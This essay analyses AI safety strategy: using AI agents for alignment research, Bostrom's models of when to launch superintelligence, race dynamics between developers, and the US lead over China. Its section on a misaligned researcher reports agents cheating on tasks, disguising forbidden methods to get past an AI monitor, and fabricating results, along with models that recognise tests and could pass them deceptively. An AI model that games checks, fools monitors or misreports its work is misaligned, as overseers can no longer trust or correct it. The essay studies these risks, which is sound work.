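One proposed remedy is to train agents on research tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they cannot, though nobody can check directly whether it has. Another is scalable oversight, which helps people judge difficult work by splitting it into easier pieces or having two AI systems debate it. Some of the pieces still require difficult judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods cannot properly recombine pieces of evidence that are connected in hidden ways. They suggest testing which methods help non-experts reach the right answer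 on problems that only experts can grade.

### A misaligned researcher

The plan faces a more serious problem if the agent doing the research is misaligned. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden method so that the AI monitor would approve it. None of the cheats became a winning method. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

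Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's documentation acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated. It also tried to estimate the length of the software tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

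A developer could use other AI systems to check the work, but *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents cannot locate such hacks well enough. Using groups of agents may make the problem worse, since Anthropic found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

Better tests can reduce cheating to raise a score, but a scheming agent could behave perfectly on every task that people can check and sabotage only the ones they can't. None of these studies found an agent doing this. However, the plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming, and people cannot safely rely on Agent 0 to verify that. They need another way to verify it before the handover, and finding one is among the foundational problems the plan was supposed to help solve.

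### Adding AI to the chance of finishing first

The earlier formula for the chance of finishing first needs only a small change to include AI's help. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up safety research, and k the factor by which it speeds up the arrival of the dangerous system. As before, r and c are the two rates without this help, and D is the delay in years. The chance that the research finishes first is

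1 − e^(−srD) × kc/(kc + sr).

The table uses the base example, in which the research takes a median of 20 years and the dangerous system arrives after a median of 5. The speed-ups are assumptions, not forecasts.

| Safety research speed-up | Dangerous system speed-up | No delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 25% |
| 5 times | None | 56% | 69% |
| 5 times | 5 times | 20% | 43% |
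| 2 times | 5 times | 9% | 21% |
| None | 5 times | 5% | 11% |

If AI speeds up only safety research, the chance rises from 20% to 56%. If it speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the chance stays at 20%, however large the speed-up. Without a delay, only the ratio of s to k matters, so how AI labour is divided matters more than how much of it there is. A company that doubled its AI workforce but kept the same split between safety and capabilities would bring both dates closer without improving the odds.

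A delay becomes more valuable when AI speeds up both sides. A two-year delay then raises the chance from 20% to 43%, as much as a ten-year delay does at human speed, because researchers can do ten years of work in two. This holds only if safety researchers keep full use of AI during the delay.

A fivefold speed-up is a large assumption. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used one of two Claude models to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The same factor applied to safety research alone would raise the chance from 20% to 31%. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not measure the full benefit of using AI. Its task had a clear score, and faster training programs also help developers build more capable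 models.

The parts of a programme that AI cannot speed up also limit the total gain. To make the whole programme five times faster, AI would have to speed up at least four-fifths of the work, even if it did that part instantly.

AI's help could also arrive too late. If the fivefold speed-up for safety research begins only after four years, the chance of finishing first falls from 56% to 38%, because there is a 50% chance that by then either the research is finished or the dangerous system has arrived. Errors also reduce the chance. If the speed-up is available from the start but 30% of the solutions that people accept are wrong, the chance of having a correct solution first is 39%. There is also a 17% chance that people believe a wrong solution is right, which may be worse than knowing they have none.

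### Who decides what the AI works on

Without deliberate effort, AI is likely to speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Developers can measure a model's speed or score on a coding test within hours. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training, but they expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. They therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which would put the chance in the table closer to 9% than to 20%.

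A developer can counter this by reserving computing power for safety research, or by limiting the use of AI to build more capable models. Paying people to design better safety tests would also help. Wen and colleagues think finding good measures is becoming the main bottleneck, now that agents can propose and run experiments. They would give agents the well-specified problems, leaving human researchers free for vaguer and riskier ones. The plan does not depend on agents having good research judgement, but people would still have to do the work that is hardest to schedule.

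Wen and colleagues hope to extend automation to problems with no clear score, which they think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would allow. Bowkis and colleagues answer that agents must perform reliably on those problems the first time, and they see minimal progress so far in training agents to do so. Much of the disagreement is about how much of alignment can be turned into problems with trustworthy scores. The 2026 results support spending money on AI labour for problems that already have such scores, but they do not justify starting a 20-year foundational programme on the assumption that AI will complete it in four years.

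## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk it removes

In the formula for the chance of finishing first, a longer delay always helps, because the formula leaves out any harm the delay causes. A 60-year delay gives the 20-year research programme a 90% chance of finishing first, but most adults alive today would die before the delay ended. If safe superintelligence could have saved them, their deaths are among the harms of the delay.

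How much is lost through delay depends mainly on whose lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated this loss twice, more than 20 years apart, with very different results.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. On this view, slow technological progress is bad because it postpones an enormous future, but extinction is far worse because it loses that future entirely. The paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then save 10 million years in expectation, while a century's delay would lose only 100 years.

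The later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Nearly all of them will be dead in a century, so even a 20-year delay is a large loss for them.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The disease will kill the patient. The operation could too, but if it succeeds, it would add many years of life. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents of building superintelligence sometimes use, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He is answering, among others, Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence.

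His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, expected life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years whenever x is below about 97%.

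Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the assumed medical advance. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which several readers doubted. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%. But the other nine would gain nothing, so any risk would shorten their expected lives.

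Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this to object that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would find the first launch morally abhorrent, and the second is arguably even worse because it might leave no survivors to have descendants.

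Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These distinctions are reasonable, but they are a reason not to treat any threshold based on life expectancy as an acceptable level of risk. The reader pointed out that this applies to the more elaborate models too. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk is still 32%.

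### How long to wait

A heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model includes this option by letting safety research reduce the risk over time. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch and m1 the risk after a successful one. The launch would kill everyone with probability p0 today, and research reduces that probability at a rate k per year. If the launch takes place after t years, expected remaining life is

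(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−kt))/m1.

The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the expected length of life afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero shows that expected life is longest when

remaining risk = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

An appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the same result as a launch date, t = (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)].

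Suppose the starting risk is 50% and k is 10%. A remaining life of 40 years gives an m0 of 2.5%, and one of 1,400 years gives an m1 of 0.07%. The best remaining risk is then about 19%, which research reaches after about 9½ years.

At the start, waiting one more year reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points, which adds 70 years of expected life (5% of 1,400), plus the year itself. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and losing an expected 700 years, which is an average loss of about 17 years. Waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year gains about as much expected life as it loses, roughly 28 years, so there is no reason to wait any longer.

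The table gives the best waiting time for other combinations in Bostrom's model. He defines the rate as a yearly percentage decrease, so the worked example gives 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
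| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4; a reader found the error by recalculating the table.) Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. Very fast research soon removes the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary, while very slow research reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

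The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk of death, so too many people die early. Using the present death rate instead lowers the optimal remaining risk to about 6% and lengthens the optimal wait from 9½ years to almost 21. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the right answer for this example is somewhere in between. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

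### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery analogy also assumes that the disease has no other treatment. If ordinary medicine reduced the yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 1%, the best remaining risk in the worked example would fall to about 8%, and the wait would grow to almost 18 years. If medicine did everything that Bostrom expects of superintelligence, m0 would equal m1, the threshold would be zero, and longer life would be no reason to accept any risk.

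Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safety research if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. One reader complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Others asked why he had left out cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

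In his replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thought there was a decent chance that cryonic preservation already works, but very few people sign up for it. People would accept longevity medicine more readily, but progress so far has been slow. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be a reason to pause as late as possible. These are reasonable hopes, but he didn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is. Anyone who thinks a medical breakthrough is likely within 20 years should favor a longer wait than the table suggests.

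### Counting future people

The same mathematics gives a very different answer when the aim is to preserve humanity. The danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction first. If the chance of that is h per year and research reduces the risk from AI at a rate of k per year, humanity is most likely to survive by launching when the remaining risk falls to h/(k + h). With an h of 0.1% and a k of 10%, that is about 1%. Research would take about 39 years to reduce the risk from 50% to that level.

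A 2021 model by Binder, as Bostrom summarises it, compares the background risk that accumulates during a wait with the one-off risk of launching a powerful AI system. In the model, the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportional terms, exactly as fast as the background risk accumulates. If the background risk never falls to zero, launching eventually is always best, because humanity would otherwise go extinct sooner or later.

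The next table compares three launch dates in the worked example. The figures are illustrations, and the last row uses the 0.1% background risk.

| | Launch now | Launch after 9½ years | Launch after 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| People alive today who die before the launch | 0% | 21% | 62% |
| Expected remaining life for a person alive today | 700 years | 900 years | 545 years |
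| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still differ by 30 years on when to launch it if they judge the outcome by different measures. Both should wait, because launching now is worse than waiting 9½ years on either measure.

Binder's model also shows how a safety discovery could backfire. A government that feared destruction in a war might estimate its own background risk at 1% a year, and would then launch its AI system once the risk from it fell to 9%. If researchers found a technique that cut that risk from 12% to 6%, the government would launch the system immediately. The rest of humanity would be better off if the government waited until the risk was down to 1%.

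Bostrom's decision to count only existing people drew the angriest criticism. Oliver Habryka called this stance "deeply sociopathic" and said society should not base its decisions on it. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, perhaps as one voter in a "moral parliament" of competing theories, and that it helps to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might live in the future. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

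Philosophers have older reasons to doubt that only effects on particular people matter. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes a woman called Clare who could conceive a child now who would live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But having the first child would not be worse for that child, whose life would probably be well worth living and who would otherwise never exist. A view that considers only harm to particular people therefore has trouble explaining why Clare should wait. Clare has a child either way, so the example does not show how bad extinction would be. Some people also deny that creating more happy people is an altruistic aim while existing people suffer. Still, Clare's case is a reason to give future people some weight.

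Giving even a small weight to future generations makes the best wait much longer. In Bostrom's case of a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for existing people is 8 months. One reader calculated that if those people gave up a tenth of their expected life for the sake of future generations, the wait would grow to 11 years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with 19% after 8 months, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend heavily on counting only existing people, since much longer waits are only slightly worse for them and far safer for everyone who comes later.

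### Waiting for a solution

These models assume that research reduces the risk a little every year, but foundational research may leave the risk almost unchanged for years until somebody solves the problem. A strategy without a deadline would mean waiting for that solution, however long it took.

Suppose the risk stays the same until researchers find a solution, which removes it completely. As in the earlier formula, the solution has a constant chance of arriving each year. If it takes a median of 20 years, the yearly rate r is about 3.5%. Waiting as long as necessary then gives people alive today an expected life of (1 + 1,400r)/(r + m0), or about 830 years. Launching immediately gives them more only if the risk is below about 41%.

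The table gives this break-even risk for three research times. The shortest is how long the 20-year programme would take if AI made it five times as fast, and the longest is the half-life of the mathematical conjectures that AI Impacts studied.

| Median time to a solution | Break-even risk for existing people | Break-even risk for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 12% | 0.6% |
| 20 years | 41% | 3% |
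| 117 years | 79% | 14% |

If the risk from an immediate launch is above the figure in the table, waiting is better. It stays better after any number of unsuccessful years, because with a constant yearly chance of success the expected remaining wait never changes. Someone who thinks unsolved alignment means a 50% chance of catastrophe would therefore support an open-ended wait for a 20-year programme, even if only existing people counted. This assumes people can recognise a solution when they have one. The case for waiting would also weaken if the failed years were evidence that the problem was harder than expected.

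### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom's threshold of 97% assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. This discounting lowers the threshold in the choice between launching now and never launching from 97% to about 44%.

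In the timing model's worked example, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years because it makes centuries of extra life worth less risk. Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which shortens the wait to 6.7 years. Finally, he counts each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. This lengthens the wait to 8.4 years, with a 21% risk at launch.

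If life afterwards were ten times as good, the wait would be 4.1 years without that last adjustment. Even an infinitely good life would justify waiting about 3½ years, because people can enjoy it only if the launch succeeds. Once later life is much better, discounting shortens the wait instead, because impatient people want that life to begin sooner.

### Pausing after AGI becomes available

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any deliberate pause between its arrival and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. Once they have solved the easiest problems, progress would slow again.

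One of his scenarios puts AGI five years away. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, it is about 39% when AGI arrives. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for three and a half months and by 25% over the following year, which brings it to 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. That is the best time to launch in this scenario, because the risk then falls by only 5% a year for five years, to about 16%, and by 2% a year after that.

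If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan in the same scenario is to skip the first five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch with about a 26% risk that everyone dies. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan brings the launch forward by five years but raises the risk by 6 percentage points.

This advice depends on a burst of safety progress whose size and length Bostrom assumes. Amodei's view that today's models are a gold mine for safety researchers supports the idea that real systems help safety research, but Byrnes's objections to leaving safety work until the end also apply here. The world could also become more dangerous once AGI exists, which would shorten the best pause. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 80%, doubling ordinary mortality cuts it from 2.2 years to 1.3. If medicine instead reduced mortality to the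 level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

With a fixed pause, decision-makers also can't act on what they learn along the way, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. The decision-makers begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time research reduces the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five. After each result, they update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

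In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because reassuring results allow people to launch sooner. Testing raises expected benefits in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%.

The tests in the model are crude, but more dangerous systems always fail them more often. This may not be true of real tests, because AI systems such as OpenAI's Astra can often recognise a test, and a deceptive system would then pass it. A run of good results would then lead people to launch early exactly when they should wait.

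### Economic growth as the benefit

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considers a different benefit, faster economic growth, and asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year people use it, and a planner decides how many years to use it.

Whether AI is worth the risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. At first, people value a year of life as much as six years of consumption. Using AI is worth the risk until they value a year of life as much as ten years of consumption, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the 10% gain in consumption.

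One version of the model that Jones presented at Markus' Academy (2023) assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. Under another common assumption, in which each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Becoming rich makes people less willing to risk their lives for more consumption. Bostrom notes that the risk they should accept in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also makes them live longer.

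Binder's model suits a single decisive launch whose danger falls while people wait. Jones's model suits a technology whose danger accumulates with use, so people can stop and keep what they have gained. In the basic form of Jones's model, pausing has no benefit because the yearly risk never changes. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a commentary on Jones's paper, extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. Houlden later found that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that pausing was worthwhile in some cases once the error was corrected.

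Faster growth could make people safer. According to Bostrom's summary of a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, humanity may be passing through a period in which it can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten that period, but it helps only if the extra wealth goes towards safety and arrives before the technology it is meant to make safe.

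### Consent and unequal stakes

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas launching superintelligence would risk everyone's. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would go a bit far, because it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch.

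Häggström also doubts that life expectancy captures what people want. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he thinks most would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does consider people's wishes for others. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still covers only people alive today, and he cares about future generations too.

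The researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery analogy leaves the patient's decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who makes it. He also thinks the decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is how people can influence it. This justifies doing the analysis, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question of who may impose the risk.

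Any single launch date would also suit some people much better than others. In the worked example, someone with 60 years left would want to wait about 13 years, while someone with 10 years left would want to launch almost at once. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Policies that give extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour shorter delays, provided those people received the benefits.

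An opposing view is that someone who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life, so preventing early deaths matters much more than extending long lives. That view would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom disagrees. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds of patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

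Häggström also objects to the paper's emphasis. He fears that policymakers will take it as support for rushing, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself and that he leaves the impersonal view for future work. In his replies, he conceded that people would probably quote the paper misleadingly.

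### When a pause goes wrong

All these calculations assume that a pause works as intended, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might not. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to try again when it would help. Development could move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, creating an overhang that lets AI advance suddenly once the pause ends. Enforcement might require oppressive surveillance, or a temporary pause could become permanent because nobody felt ready to end it.

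One reader replied that many of these points describe a failed pause and are not arguments against a successful one. That is true, but campaigners can only choose to attempt a pause, so the chance of failure counts against the attempt.

The worked example shows roughly how high a chance of failure is tolerable. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk, and a failed pause still takes 9½ years but leaves that risk unchanged. For existing people, the pause is worth attempting if its chance of failure is below about 59%. If a failed pause instead raises the risk to 75%, perhaps because of an overhang, the chance of failure has to be below 32%. When the aim is humanity's survival, the two limits are 98% and 54%. Wasted years matter very little on that measure, so the main reason not to try would be fear that the pause would make AI more dangerous.

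## How companies and governments weigh waiting against racing

The estimates of how long to wait for superintelligence assumed that one decision-maker sets the launch date. Several companies in at least two countries are trying to build it, and each can postpone only its own launch. A company may believe that everyone would be safer after a year's delay and still refuse to delay alone, because its rivals would use the year to get ahead.

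Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, telling the people in charge about the danger will not be enough to slow them down.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

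Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Cutting corners can decide the race when µ is small, but it gains little when µ is large because skill mostly decides the outcome.

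The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner is certain to succeed. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its chance of building a successful AI rises from 50% to about 54% (0.595 × 0.9), so it benefits from the cut. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would reduce a team's chance of success from 25% to 24%, so they stop.

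The result is a 50% risk of disaster. Each team has a 25% chance of success, half of what it would have if both stayed completely safe. Both teams would prefer the safe outcome, but a team that chose complete safety while the other did not would usually lose.

The general formula for this case, with n teams, is

s = µ/(e × n),

or complete safety if the result is more than 1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth e × s to it. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and it has a 1/n chance of that. The equilibrium is the level of safety at which the gain and the loss are equal.

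### What rivals know about each other

If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, because they need to in order to win. In the two-team example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is equally good, so it gains nothing by taking the extra risk.

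The table gives the risk of disaster in four versions of the race, calculated from the model's formulas. Each of the last three rows changes one assumption from the first row.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
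| µ of 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

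Their most surprising result is that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. They point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so this result alone doesn't justify secrecy. The model covers only knowledge of how capable a rival is. Knowing how careful the rival is could make the race safer, since two companies that want to keep a safety agreement each need to check that the other is keeping it.

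The model has no regulators, customers or lawsuits, all the teams agree about the risk, and nobody can stop and start again. It shows that sensible people can produce a dangerous race, but its percentages are not estimates of the real danger. Its result about leads suggests that the next thing to measure is the size of any lead American companies have over Chinese ones. If the lead is large, they can use some of it for safety work without being overtaken.

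### How far ahead the United States is

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It begins with estimates that Chinese models are about 6–7 months behind American ones and would be about 13–14 months behind if Chinese companies could not make use of American progress.

The first estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average gap of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

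The second estimate starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the American companies should have a lead of about 13 months. The institute attributes the missing 6½ months to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distillation, the Chinese companies can buy training data for less a few months after American companies do, copy efficiency improvements that have already worked, or steal secrets.

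Other estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months and quotes Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, as saying it could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could grow to about nine months because American officials have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies are blocking distillation.

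Rankings of individual models change too quickly to settle the matter. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

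80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, arguing against any slowdown. He said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and so every month counts. His argument assumes that each month of American delay shortens that lead by a month. ChinaTalk disagrees, because part of China's progress depends on learning from new American models.

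If American companies kept developing AI at full speed but held each model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would go six months longer without new models to copy, so the true gap could stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk also considers limits on development itself, such as less computing power or less use of AI in research. It expects these limits to erase a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it.

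The institute's figures give a rough idea of why. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead, leaving them about three months ahead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose their present lead entirely.

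One common objection is that Chinese companies get more out of each chip. Some of their methods have been very good, but ChinaTalk replies that American companies can copy these too and, with more chips, can run more experiments to find their own. A stronger objection is that an American slowdown would use up the lead faster if Chinese companies could no longer take data from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that other companies harvest from its models by 90–99%. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these measures last, China will fall further behind, so a slowdown would start from a larger lead, but China's remaining progress will be its own and will not slow when American progress does.

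The measures may not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies can hide a model's reasoning more easily than its actions, so a Chinese developer can still learn from the code an American model writes and the steps it takes. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models for distillation in five months.

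The analysis is most convincing about release delays, but for many dangers these are the least useful way to slow down. A company can misuse a model, lose control of it or let it help build a more capable one without releasing it. Limits on development address these dangers, but they use up the American lead. During a complete stop, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they had nearly caught up. Only then would they be limited by having a sixteenth of the computing power.

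A month's pause could also put a company further behind in the future than it does now. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. A rival that has fully automated its research might do several months' work in that time. The same applies between countries, so a seven-month lead may allow a shorter pause in 2028 than it would now.

Even on favourable assumptions, the lead is short compared with the time foundational research needs. The earlier example assumed a 20-year programme and dangerous systems in five years. The exponential formula gives that programme a 20% chance of finishing first without a delay, 22% with a seven-month delay and 23% with a 14-month delay. If AI makes both kinds of work five times as fast, the chances with those delays rise to 28% and 35%. An American slowdown that lasts only as long as the lead could therefore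 help a lot with work that is almost ready, but it would do little for a programme that needs decades.

A government may also never feel that its lead is large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be first. Several had told her that it should extend its lead before slowing down, but none had a clear answer. She writes that, in practice, the answer seems to be the larger the better. Policies to extend the lead include advancing American AI, even through recursive self-improvement, so a government that plans to slow down later could keep speeding up indefinitely.

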